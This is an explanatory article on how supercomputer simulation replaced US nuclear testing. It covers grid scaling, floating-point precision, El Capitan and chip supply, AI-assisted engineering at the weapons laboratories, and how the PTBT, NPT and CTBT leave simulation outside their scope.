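# Supercomputers and nuclear weapons: simulation, test ban treaties and export controls on computing power

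## How supercomputers serve nuclear weapons work, and which rules apply

A supercomputer links thousands of processors so that they can work on one problem together. Weather services, universities and companies use them to simulate the atmosphere, stars, aircraft and new materials. States with nuclear weapons use them to model how those weapons behave, and the United States has relied heavily on this modeling since it stopped explosive testing in 1992. Governments call goods with both civilian and military uses "dual-use". Computers are a difficult case because the same hardware can improve storm forecasts or serve a weapons laboratory, and examining the machine doesn't show which use is intended. Since the Cold War the US government has limited which computers, and more recently which chips, its companies may sell abroad.

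### What a simulation does

In 1922 the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson proposed forecasting the weather by solving equations, and estimated that a timely forecast would take 64,000 people doing the sums. *Weather Simulations*, a course by Henty, Farsarakis and colleagues from the supercomputing centre EPCC, uses his idea to explain simulation in general. A program divides a region into a three-dimensional grid of cells and gives each cell values such as temperature, pressure and wind speed. It then applies the laws of physics to calculate those values a short time later. It repeats this time step until it reaches the moment the user wants to know about.

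A grid cell holds only one average value for each quantity, so the grid blurs anything smaller than a cell (LibreTexts, *Grid Points*). Henty and colleagues say that a model needs about four grid points to represent a feature. A thunderstorm 4 km across therefore needs a grid spacing of 1 km, which is finer than most weather models use. Modellers represent processes too small for the grid, such as the fall of raindrops, with approximate formulas fitted to observations. Weapons codes, the programs that model how a nuclear weapon behaves, similarly depend on observations. According to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a study of computing for the US weapons programme, they still rely heavily on data from past underground tests, and their predictions become doubtful outside the range of those tests.

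Finer cells reduce the need for such fitting, but they require much more computation. A cube with 100 cells along each side has a million cells. If the simulation runs for 1,000 time steps and updates every cell once per step, it performs a billion cell updates. Halving the width of the cells raises their number to 8 million. The time steps must also be half as long, because the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy condition requires that the fastest wave in the simulation cross no more than about one cell per step. The simulation then needs 2,000 steps and 16 billion cell updates, 16 times as many as before.

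| Cells along each side | Cells in all | Time steps | Cell updates | Work compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 |
| 200 | 8 million | 2,000 | 16 billion | 16 |
| 400 | 64 million | 4,000 | 256 billion | 256 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 10,000 | 10 trillion | 10,000 |

Doubling the horizontal resolution of a weather model often multiplies the computation by only eight, because modellers can leave the number of vertical layers alone. The model then has four times the cells and takes twice the steps, as NCAR (2008), the US atmospheric research centre, taught at a summer school. The European weather centre, ECMWF, reported an eightfold rise in 2023, when it moved a set of forecasts from an 18 km grid to a 9 km one. The factor can still reach 16 in astrophysics. *Simulating observable structures due to a perturbed interstellar medium* (2021) models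 gas around a star on a spherical grid, and doubling the angular resolution gave four times the cells and cut the permitted time step to roughly a quarter.

In *Towards Specialized Supercomputers for Climate Sciences*, Hoefler, Calotoiu and colleagues (2024) calculated the computing needs of ICON, a German-led weather and climate model. The model can take time steps of up to 88 seconds on a grid of about 10 km, but only 11 seconds at 1.23 km. A 30-year climate run on the finer grid needs about 1.1 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. They estimated that this would take about 13 days on one of the world's largest supercomputers.

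Buying more processors solves only part of the problem, because processors can divide up the cells but the time steps must run one after another. The Next Platform's *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds* cites a passage on this from the National Academies study. Making a three-dimensional simulation of a chemical explosive ten times finer requires a thousand times the storage, and the run takes at least ten times as long even if the extra processors share the work perfectly. A job that took several weeks would take a year or more.

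### FLOPS and double precision

Engineers measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with some bits storing the digits and others storing the position of the point. One operation is typically one addition or multiplication of two such numbers. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second and an exaflop is 10^18. The word "compute" can mean either a machine's speed or the total number of operations in a job, such as the climate run above.

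The TOP500 list is the usual ranking of supercomputers, based on how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations. TOP500 (2026) put a Chinese machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, first in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops. It displaced El Capitan, which belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. El Capitan runs at 1.809 exaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), and the order had not changed by November.

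These ranking speeds overstate how fast the machines run many physics codes. LineShine reached 22 petaflops, one hundredth of its ranking speed, on a second test that resembles those codes more closely because it spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. Hoefler and colleagues assumed the same 1% efficiency for their climate run and called that assumption optimistic.

The TOP500 test uses double-precision arithmetic. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (2024) lists the standard sizes as 16 bits for half precision, 32 for single and 64 for double. Single precision keeps about 7 significant decimal digits and double precision about 16. Rounding errors can build up over repeated calculations, so single precision can be inadequate even though few instruments measure anything to seven digits.

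*A wider state, not wider arithmetic, for single-precision time integration* (Barad, 2026) gives an example of how rounding errors build up. Near one million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.0625 apart, so if a computer adds 0.03 to a million, it rounds the answer back to a million. After a thousand such additions the total is still a million, when it should be 1,000,030. If the computer adds 0.05 instead, it rounds each addition up to 0.0625, so after 10,000 additions the total is 1,000,625 when it should be 1,000,500. The same errors occur when a simulation adds a small change to a large stored value at every step. Shorter steps mean smaller changes and more additions, so past a certain point refining the simulation makes the rounding error worse. Barad, who works at NASA, found this in simulations of an aircraft wing. Compared with double precision, single precision overstated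 the lift by 2.1% on the first grid, 4.5% on a finer one and 7.7% on the finest.

Chaotic systems also amplify small errors. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz stopped a weather simulation and restarted it from stored values with three decimal places instead of six. Henty and colleagues recount that he got a completely different forecast.

Mazumder, Budanaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Bloats Your Floats?* that at practical grid sizes the coarseness of the grid causes much larger errors than rounding does, so the extra digits of 64-bit numbers are wasted. In their tests of a standard equation for one-dimensional fluid flow, switching from double to single precision made almost no difference with 100 cells per unit length. With 500 cells the error grew by a factor of 1.7, and with 10,000 by a factor of about 100,000. Their result is reasonably consistent with Barad's. Lower precision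 is often safe on coarse grids but becomes dangerous on very fine ones. The weapons laboratories want much finer grids than they have now, so they will probably keep needing double precision, or a good substitute, for at least part of their work.

Chip makers have meanwhile moved away from double precision, because most AI work runs well on 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. Barad notes that Nvidia's B200 chip does double-precision arithmetic at half its single-precision speed, while its successor, Blackwell Ultra, does it at one sixty-fourth. Software may recover some of the lost speed. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues for emulation, in which a chip builds one 64-bit result from many 8-bit ones. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, reply that the method helps only with large matrix multiplications, which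 they estimate make up under 10% of scientific computing, and that it can triple the memory a job needs. They work for AMD, which sells chips with fast double precision, so they have an interest in the answer. Barad uses a less demanding method, storing each value as a pair of single-precision numbers. This method calculated the wing's lift to within 0.3% of the double-precision figure and ran 1.6 to 2.7 times faster.

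This matters for export rules because, if such methods spread, a chip's low double-precision speed will be a weaker guide to what it can do for physics.

### The same machines, civilian and military

Civilian and weapons computing share methods as well as machines. According to the National Academies study, weapons codes have to model the flow of materials under pressure and the movement of neutrons and radiation, among other things. The programs that Świrydowicz and colleagues used to represent ordinary scientific computing cover compressible flow, heat conduction, neutron transport in reactors and the behaviour of materials. Astrophysicists need much of the same mathematics, as do researchers trying to produce fusion energy by compressing small fuel capsules. The National Academies study uses a fusion capsule to show how far demand for computing exceeds supply, since a full three-dimensional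 calculation that includes the grain of the capsule's shell is still impractical.

Civilian work alone can fill the largest supercomputers. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) describes a global atmosphere model with a 3.3 km grid that used 8,192 nodes of Frontier, an open-science machine at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. El Capitan exists for weapons work, but scientists have also used it to model earthquakes and tsunamis, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

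Weapons laboratories were early customers for fast computers, and for decades among the most important. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, relied on large teams of human calculators, and Los Alamos installed an electronic computer, MANIAC, in 1952. Weather services often bought from the same makers. The European weather centre started running a Cray-1 in October 1978. When the centre chose the machine, the manufacturer's only earlier product was a demonstration machine at Los Alamos, according to *ECMWF*, a history of the centre's early computers. According to The Next Platform, the weapons laboratories had the largest concentrations of computing power until the big internet companies overtook them. AI data centres now absorb so much hardware that only 27 new machines entered the TOP500 in November 2026, the fewest since the list began in 1993.

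A fast computer does not by itself give anyone a working weapons simulation. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for the US Congress, point out that such simulations depend on codes and data that come partly from real nuclear tests, and that the few countries with this material guard it closely. A country that has tested already is in a different position. More computing power can let it test less or not at all, and can help it hide its progress. (How much computing a weapon really needs was the central dispute of the 1990s.)

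### Treaties and export controls

Three treaties restrict nuclear testing or the spread of nuclear weapons. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 (PTBT) bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to help them do so. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones, but has not yet entered into force. Neither test ban covers computer simulation.

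Unlike treaties, which bind states, export controls prohibit companies from selling controlled goods abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on dual-use goods.

One kind of control depends on what the item is. The government sets a technical limit, and anything above it needs a licence, at least for some destinations. In the 1990s the limit for computers was a speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A seller can check a computer's speed before signing a contract, so this kind of rule is fairly easy to follow and enforce, but it goes out of date quickly. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that ordinary new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and that the executive branch had raised the limit several times since 1998. A buyer can also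 link many modest computers into a cluster that does the work of a large one.

The other kind of control depends on who will use the item, or for what. An end-use control requires a licence when the exporter knows that the goods will go into a nuclear weapons programme, even if a bank could receive the same goods without one. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence. These rules do not become outdated as processors get faster, but they depend on knowing what happens after delivery. To find this out, Congress required officials in 1997 to check exported high-performance computers at the buyer's site. Many critics told Congress that the checks did not work and that machines were reaching foreign users whose purposes the US government did not clearly know. Others, including much of the computer industry, thought the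 effort was pointless because buyers could get comparable machines elsewhere and the restrictions would only cost American firms sales.

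## How the United States replaced nuclear tests with simulation

The United States carried out its 1,054th and last nuclear test on 23 September 1992, under the Nevada desert. Webster and Nicholas, two senior managers at Los Alamos, wrote thirty years later that the government had announced only a short-term moratorium, and that nobody knew this test would be the last for decades. The weapons laboratories still had to vouch for the warheads in the stockpile, but they could no longer resolve doubts about them with a nuclear test.

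Computers had played a supporting role in designing those warheads. Designers calculated whether a proposed weapon was feasible, tested it underground, and then adjusted the code until it matched the test. The National Academies committee that studied the programme's computing in 2023 credited this combination of calculation and testing with producing today's stockpile. The calculations were crude by later standards because the machines had so little speed and memory that designers had to treat a weapon as perfectly symmetrical, which reduces the problem to one or two dimensions. Adding a third dimension to a grid with 1,000 cells along each side increases the number of cells from a million to a billion.

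In 1995 the government launched the Stockpile Stewardship Program to keep the warheads safe and reliable without nuclear explosive tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the three weapons laboratories, now runs it. A branch called Advanced Simulation and Computing supplies the computers and codes. NNSA (2024) traces the branch's history from its first teraflop machine, which performed about 10^12 operations per second, to El Capitan, which reached 1.742 exaflops in November 2024. Speed increased about 1.7 million times in less than 30 years.

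### El Capitan

El Capitan was the weapons laboratories' first exascale machine. It arrived later than the National Academies committee had expected, which was 2023. *Aires Tide Designed with AI, Supercomputers, and 3D Printing*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com, puts its cost at about $600 million. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's annual report for 2024 gives its theoretical peak speed as 2.79 exaflops and says it has more than 11,000 nodes, each a powerful computer. The machine needs 35 megawatts of power, and Livermore spent $100 million on the electricity and cooling. The laboratory planned to move it to classified work early in 2025 and to keep a smaller related machine, Tuolumne, for unclassified research.

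El Capitan led the TOP500 list until LineShine overtook it in June 2026. El Capitan is still second on the November list, at 1.809 exaflops.

The gain for weapons work is smaller than these speeds imply. In *Scaling El Capitan*, a set of lecture slides, Judy Hill (2025), who leads the Livermore group that prepares codes for the machine, compares it with its predecessor, Sierra. Hill reports that one El Capitan processor solves the TOP500 equations 7.1 times as fast as one of Sierra's but moves numbers to and from memory only 4.2 times as fast. On a standard fusion problem, one El Capitan node ran Livermore's newest code 2.35 times as fast as one Sierra node. The largest fluid-mixing simulation that Sierra could run had 97.5 billion cells and took 4,096 nodes, and El Capitan ran it twice as fast on 2,048.

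El Capitan also has far more nodes, so the whole machine can do roughly ten times as much work of this kind as Sierra, although its peak speed is 22 times higher. In its annual report, Livermore promised a "factor-of-20 leap" in weapons modelling, which looks optimistic for codes that resemble the mixing problem.

The mixing problem once took up all of Sierra, but the larger El Capitan can run five copies of it at once, each with slightly different inputs. Laboratories need these repeated runs to judge how far they can trust an answer.

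### How a simulation earns trust without a new test

The work starts with the records of old tests. If a code contains a number that nobody can measure directly, modellers can run the code for a past test with several values of that number and keep the one that reproduces the measured result. This method, called calibration, works well for small departures from the weapon that was tested.

However, a code can match a test because its errors cancel out. If a result is the sum of two effects whose true values are 6 and 4, a code that calculates them as 7 and 3 also gives 10 and agrees with the test. If a change to the object then doubles the first effect, the true answer becomes 16 but the code gives 17. Calibration against the old result could not have revealed the mistake. Checking the code against a variety of tests makes such a coincidence less likely, but the United States has run no new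 nuclear tests since 1992.

The warheads have meanwhile kept changing, even without deliberate redesign. According to the National Academies committee, this is because manufacturers no longer make some of the original materials, production methods have changed, and the materials inside a warhead age. Plutonium is the best-known example. Livermore has tried to get better data on ageing with Nightwatch, a temperature logger that sits inside a weapon's shell for decades. NNSA accepted it for the stockpile in 2024.

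Laboratory experiments supply some of the information that new tests would have given. In a subcritical experiment, chemical explosives put nuclear material under extreme conditions, but no self-sustaining chain reaction can begin. Livermore led one on 14 May 2024, almost 1,000 feet underground in Nevada. It was the first such US experiment since 2021 and began a series called Nimble. The team recorded how the material behaved inside a sealed vessel, and the laboratories will use the data to improve their models. Other experiments involve no nuclear material. For the W80-4, a warhead for a new bomber-launched missile, the laboratories have been testing new explosives, ageing effects and complete sets of development hardware.

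Each of these experiments checks one part of the physics or of the weapon. Only the simulation combines these parts into a prediction for a whole warhead, and no US experiment since 1992 has been able to check that prediction directly.

To estimate how wrong a simulation's prediction might be, scientists run it many times, varying the uncertain inputs within plausible limits to see how much the result changes. The number of runs can grow quickly with the number of inputs. With ten uncertain inputs, trying a high and a low value for each in every combination takes 2^10 runs, or 1,024. Statistical sampling can reduce that number, but the laboratories also want finer grids and more realistic physics, which increase the computation in each run. If halving the cell width makes each run take 16 times as much computation, then 100 runs on the finer grid take as much as 1,600 runs on the original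 one.

### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) to turn these results into a judgement. As an invented example without units, suppose that part of a system performs properly only if a certain quantity reaches 50, and the best estimate of that quantity is 60. The margin is 10. If the uncertainty from the repeated runs and experiments is 4, the margin divided by the uncertainty is 2.5.

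If the ratio is above 1, the system should still work even if the estimate is wrong by the full uncertainty. In the example, the quantity would be 56 instead of 60, still above the threshold of 50. If the ratio is below 1, analysts can't rule out failure. The threshold is uncertain too, so the uncertainty of 4 has to cover possible errors in both the threshold and the estimate. Specialists call the threshold a performance cliff because the system may stop working reliably once the quantity crosses it.

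| Invented case | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Better data or simulation reduces the uncertainty | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Ageing reduces the margin and adds to the uncertainty | 7 | 5 | 1.4 |
| The analysts overlooked something, and the real uncertainty is 12 | 10 | 12 | 0.8 |

More computing power can help in the second case without any change to the warhead, and this is a large part of the argument for buying faster machines. The last case is worrying because analysts who have overlooked something will still report a ratio of 2.5. The National Academies committee wrote that the limits within which the models are accurate are not well understood, and that past tests explored only small regions. It also reported that all recent assessments had found high ratios for the existing weapons. Those ratios are reassuring to the extent that the laboratories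 have estimated their uncertainty correctly.

The laboratories use this evidence in a formal assessment of the stockpile every year. Livermore completed its 29th cycle in fiscal year 2024, covering one type of bomb and two types of warhead. Its scientists used the subcritical experiments to judge the effects of ageing plutonium, and detailed three-dimensional simulations to explain anomalies in stockpiled weapons. Livermore and Los Alamos then reviewed each other's weapons. The two laboratories have different designs and codes, so one can catch the other's mistakes. But both still depend on the same history of US testing, and both could miss the same problem if the tests never covered the relevant conditions.

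### What computing can't yet do

NNSA paid for the National Academies study, and the weapons laboratories briefed the committee, so its conclusion that the agency needs much more computing power isn't surprising, but the technical reasons for it are fairly specific. The committee found that how much computing is enough depends on the aim. The laboratories already routinely ran simulations to compare different modelling assumptions with experiments. Simulating every relevant physical process in full detail was out of reach, and would remain so on the exascale machines then being built.

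The National Academies committee's main practical complaint was that a single very large calculation takes weeks to months on an exascale machine, which is too slow for exploring many alternatives. *National Nuclear Security Administration Cannot Continue With 'Business as Usual'* (Blatt, 2023) summarises the committee's advice as cutting such runs from months to days. El Capitan doesn't solve this problem, because the committee had already taken it into account. The study identified three jobs that need more than an exascale machine can offer: predicting how ageing plutonium affects weapons, assessing margins and uncertainties, and checking that future systems can survive re-entry into the atmosphere.

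The committee also doubted that NNSA could keep buying computers the way it had. Cloud companies now have far more influence over chip design than the weapons programme does, and they often keep their best hardware for themselves. One company, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), was building all the American exascale systems. The laboratories were also losing skilled people to better-paid jobs in industry. The committee thought quantum computers too immature to build a 20-year strategy on, and expected artificial intelligence to complement physical simulation without replacing it.

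Its most serious finding was that the calibrated methods may be invalid if a weapon's design, manufacture or even age changes. Critics of relying on simulation can therefore argue that codes tuned to old tests may fail on new designs. The laboratories answer that their understanding has improved a great deal since 1992. Pincus (2023), in *The U.S. Has Enough Nuclear Weapons to Destroy the World*, quotes Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, as saying that the United States knows more about nuclear weapons now than when it was testing them.

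Livermore applies this answer to the W87-1, a warhead planned for deployment on a new land-based missile in the early 2030s. It will be the first modern US warhead made entirely of newly manufactured parts. Livermore says in its annual report that better tools will allow "confident certification of the new warhead without nuclear explosive testing". By the time of that report, Los Alamos had produced the first plutonium core that met all the requirements for the W87-1, after more than eight years of work on manufacturing and qualification.

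Hruby may well be right, but knowing existing weapons better doesn't settle how far a prediction can stretch. What matters is the distance between a new weapon and the ones the country has tested. The W80-4 reuses existing designs, and the W87-1 is officially a modification, so both are easier cases than a weapon with no close relative in the test record. Livermore's statement about the W87-1 is also a forecast by the laboratory that is designing it. The committee itself took a middle position. It accepted that simulation has to carry the load for significant changes if there are no tests, and argued that this requires codes that depend less on calibration, supported by new experiments. (Some officials would rather test again.)

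NNSA's present leadership wants to move further from the old designs. Brandon Williams, who now heads the agency, writes in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that he wants to develop weapons beyond those already planned, quickly enough to influence rivals. Such weapons would make the objection about old tests harder to answer, unless the laboratories stay close to designs they know.

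### The shortage of suitable chips

Sandia, the weapons laboratory that handles much of the engineering around the nuclear parts, has said it is worried about the chip industry's move away from double precision. Steve Monk, who manages Sandia's high-performance computing team, called the outlook "a bit stressful" in Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* (May 2026). Shortages add to the problem because the laboratories compete for supplies with companies building AI data centres.

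The chip makers haven't abandoned scientific customers altogether. AMD, whose processors run El Capitan, is releasing a version of its chips for scientific computing. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is weaker at double precision than the last one by some measures, according to the chip analyst Ian Cutress. An Nvidia executive replied that the company is still committed to science and wants a balanced chip that can run real scientific programs as well as AI.

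Sandia has responded by testing alternatives before it needs them. Its Vanguard programme tries out unusual hardware on a modest scale. The first Vanguard machine, Astra, showed in 2018 that Arm processors, a type best known from mobile phones, could handle large simulations. Los Alamos later installed Venado, a full-size machine that uses them in part. In December 2025 Sandia announced the second Vanguard machine, Spectra, which contains 128 accelerators from the Israeli start-up NextSilicon. El Capitan has almost 44,000 processors, so Spectra is large enough to show whether the idea works but too small to take over the weapons workload.

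NextSilicon's chip, Maverick-2, can do double-precision arithmetic and rearranges its own circuits while a program runs. It is designed to spend less time and energy moving data to and from memory, which could matter more than raw speed for many physics codes. The company's chief executive says that it can be up to ten times faster at half the power, and that users don't need to rewrite their programs. Sandia National Laboratories' *Not the largest supercomputer, but maybe the most interesting* treats the claim about rewriting as something to evaluate. If true, it would be valuable, since moving weapons codes to new hardware can take years.

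By May 2026 Spectra had passed general supercomputing tests. Sandia planned to decide in the autumn whether to try problems that closely resemble its nuclear security work. In November NextSilicon announced that it had delivered four of the accelerators to Los Alamos, where researchers will run some of the laboratory's complex simulation codes on them. None of this yet shows that the chip can handle such work at full scale. Sandia's scientists mostly want to avoid depending on two large companies that now have other priorities.

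Los Alamos, meanwhile, has made its largest commitment to Nvidia. NNSA (2026) announced in July that the laboratory will get two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which HPE will build with Nvidia's Rubin generation of chips. The agency expects them to be fully in service in 2027 and 2028. It emphasised the new processors' memory speed and their ability to run AI agents alongside conventional simulations, but gave no double-precision speed. Choosing HPE again also leaves the agency dependent on one builder, which the National Academies committee had criticised.

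In June 2026 Livermore also put a more ordinary cluster, Lynx, into service for weapons simulation and other security work, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Lawrence Livermore deploys Lynx supercomputer for stockpile stewardship* (2026).

### Artificial intelligence in the laboratories

The weapons laboratories were using machine learning well before chatbots became popular. In 2019, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set up a project called Vidya to bring together its machine learning work for the stockpile. Its aims include making design work more efficient, learning from sparse data, and producing models whose results people can check and explain. Sparse data is a particular difficulty because most machine learning improves with more examples, and the laboratories can't conduct more nuclear tests.

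Livermore's most advanced public work of this kind is in fusion research, where scientists can build a fuel capsule and test it. Hill describes a project called ICECap, which aims to automate millions of simulations. It runs batches of capsule simulations on El Capitan, checks how well each design tolerates small variations, and uses machine learning to choose the next batch. A related Livermore project, MADA, now uses large language models as semi-autonomous assistants in fusion design. Its principal investigator, Jon Belof, told NEI Magazine that many people had found the original idea of combining AI with shockwave physics strange.

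Commercial AI models have since moved onto classified machines. Venado, which Los Alamos installed in 2024, runs models from OpenAI and other companies on its own network. It ranks only 26th in the world by TOP500 speed, but its designers built it for AI. Williams says the government licensed a leading commercial model with safety restrictions configured for national security work. The classified computers have no connection to outside networks, so the model's answers stay with the government. Williams favours using AI to help design and build weapons, but says the decision to use them belongs to the president alone.

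The most prominent result so far is Aires Tide, an 11-foot cone that carries instruments instead of a warhead. It is meant to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. The laboratories developed it under the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative launched in November 2025 to link the national laboratories' supercomputers with AI.

Daniel Turner, who led the work at Sandia, explained the method in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. Engineers connected an OpenAI model to their simulation software. An engineer might ask for a structure that held the instruments in a certain place without overheating, and the model would set up and run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. The simulations of heat flow and vibration ran on El Capitan. Turner said that engineers had previously spent nearly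 all their time preparing such runs by hand. The team printed the metal body as seven nested pieces in less than a week.

NNSA (2026) said in a June announcement that the result was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports a smaller speedup. The work took five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, instead of the usual two years or so, which is just under five times faster. NNSA may have been comparing a narrower part of the process. 3D printing also accounts for some of the saving, and the published figures don't separate its effect from that of AI.

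In May 2026 the team dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at about 32,000 feet over the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Instruments recorded shock and vibration, and the team recovered one of the vehicles. The drops could check the vehicle's stability and instruments but not whether it would survive the heat of re-entry. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height reaches only about 440 metres per second, while a long-range missile's warhead enters the atmosphere at several kilometres per second. Sandia describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator that it doesn't intend to produce.

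Engineers could build Aires Tide, put it in a wind tunnel and drop it, so they had a good chance of finding out if the AI had suggested a poor structure. They can't check a warhead design with a nuclear test while the moratorium lasts, so an AI system that proposes one would have to rely on the same calibrated codes and partial experiments as a human designer. A system that searches for the best score in a simulation may even tend to select designs that score well because the simulation is wrong. The National Academies committee wrote in 2023 that physical simulation would remain at the core of the work. AI has improved greatly since then, but the committee's reason still applies, because better AI doesn't add to the record of nuclear tests.

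### Other nuclear-weapon states

The other four recognised nuclear-weapon states have announced no nuclear tests since 1996, and they face a similar problem. Britain used to test in Nevada, so the US moratorium stopped British testing too. France ended its tests in 1996 and also turned to simulation backed by laboratory experiments. Britain and France share an experimental facility in eastern France for this work. Russia and China publish much less about how they maintain their warheads.

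China's lead on the TOP500 list is weak evidence about its weapons work. LineShine belongs to a national computing centre, and neither TOP500 nor Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* mentions any weapons use. China also has much less test data to check its codes against, because it has carried out about 45 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States.

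## The test ban treaties and why they leave simulation out

The test ban treaties prohibit only nuclear explosions, so the nuclear powers were free to replace underground tests with computer simulations. Diplomats saw this while they were still writing the CTBT, and in 1995 and 1996 several governments tried to get a wider ban. They failed partly because nobody could say how inspectors would check compliance, and partly because the nuclear powers wouldn't have signed it.

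### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific exposed a Japanese trawler to radiation. A month later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing. *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry, 1998) lists his proposal first among the calls for a ban that followed the test. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating in 1958 but disagreed over inspections. Distant instruments couldn't reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It first asked for about 20 visits a year and later lowered this to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three.

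The PTBT of 1963 avoided the dispute over inspections by allowing most underground tests. Its first article prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. An underground explosion breaks the treaty only if it spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that set it off. Governments could detect explosions in the three banned environments from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

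France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The three powers that had negotiated it moved their tests underground. *Remedying the limitations of the CTBT* (Evans, 2020) quotes the legal scholar David Koplow, who judged that the treaty cut fallout but slowed neither the pace of explosions nor the development of weapons. India's negotiators later cited this outcome as a warning.

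### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers

Article I of the NPT bars the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone and from helping any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. A government that knowingly gave such a state a weapons code, or a computer to run one, could therefore breach Article I without shipping any nuclear material. The ban on assistance doesn't cover help among the five, so Britain and France can share an experimental facility. The treaty counts only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are non-nuclear-weapon states under it, regardless of any weapons they have built since.

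In Article II, the states without nuclear weapons make the matching promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire them, or seek help in manufacturing them. Evans quotes another lawyer, Lisa Tabassi, who finds it hard to imagine how such a state could carry out a nuclear test and still comply. Whether the article covers simulation is less clear. Evans reads "manufacture" narrowly, as the physical construction of a weapon, which would leave out design work, but he acknowledges that other specialists read it more widely. On the narrow reading, a government could run weapons codes for years without breaching Article II. On the wider reading, this would be a breach, but someone would have to infer from the calculations that the government meant to build a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal removed that doubt for Iran by explicitly covering computer models.

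Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium from civilian use to explosives. Exporters may supply these states with nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, only under safeguards. This rule doesn't cover general-purpose supercomputers. The drafters put the checks on material because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without it, and this remains a sensible choice. However, accounting for all of a country's nuclear material doesn't show inspectors how the country has used its computers.

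Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. Whether better simulation breaches this duty has long been disputed.

Mistry reports that many non-nuclear states understood Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to include a comprehensive test ban, because a ban would stop the nuclear powers from improving their weapons. Critics argue that these states have lost much of what they bargained for if laboratories can extend a warhead's life, or even improve it, by experiment and calculation. Evans argues along these lines. The International Court of Justice gave the critics further support in July 1996, when it advised that the nuclear states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them. On this view, a government can hardly be negotiating in good faith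 to give up its arsenal while it pays for laboratories meant to maintain that arsenal for decades.

Defenders of simulation argue that Article VI of the NPT requires negotiation, and that its drafters could have included a freeze on weapons in the meantime but did not. Simulation also made it easier for the United States to stop testing, one of the main things supporters of Article VI wanted. Some nuclear-weapon states go further and claim that the NPT gives them a right to keep and refine their weapons, but the legal scholar Daniel Joyner, whom Evans cites, finds no basis for such a right in the text.

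The defenders have the better case on the wording, because running a simulation can't by itself breach a duty to negotiate. It can be evidence of bad faith, though, and that evidence is stronger if the simulation helps develop a new weapon than if it helps engineers check whether an old one is still safe. The present NNSA leadership's wish for new weapons therefore supports the critics' case more than routine maintenance did.

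### The word "explosion" in the CTBT

Article I of the CTBT is only two sentences long in the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). Each party promises "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and not to cause, encourage or take part in one anywhere else. The quoted wording comes from the 1963 treaty, without its list of environments.

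Evans applies the standard rules of treaty interpretation, which begin with the ordinary meaning of the words. A test is a procedure for finding out how well something works, and an explosion is a sudden, violent release of energy, so together the words describe a physical event. A subcritical experiment produces no self-sustaining chain reaction, and a computer simulation involves no nuclear material, so neither falls under Article I. The behaviour of governments since 1996 supports this reading. The United States and Russia have carried out subcritical experiments, and Evans notes that other states have protested little. Indonesia did circulate a statement about an American experiment of July 1997, recalling that it had given up its own proposal for a wider ban "for the sake of consensus".

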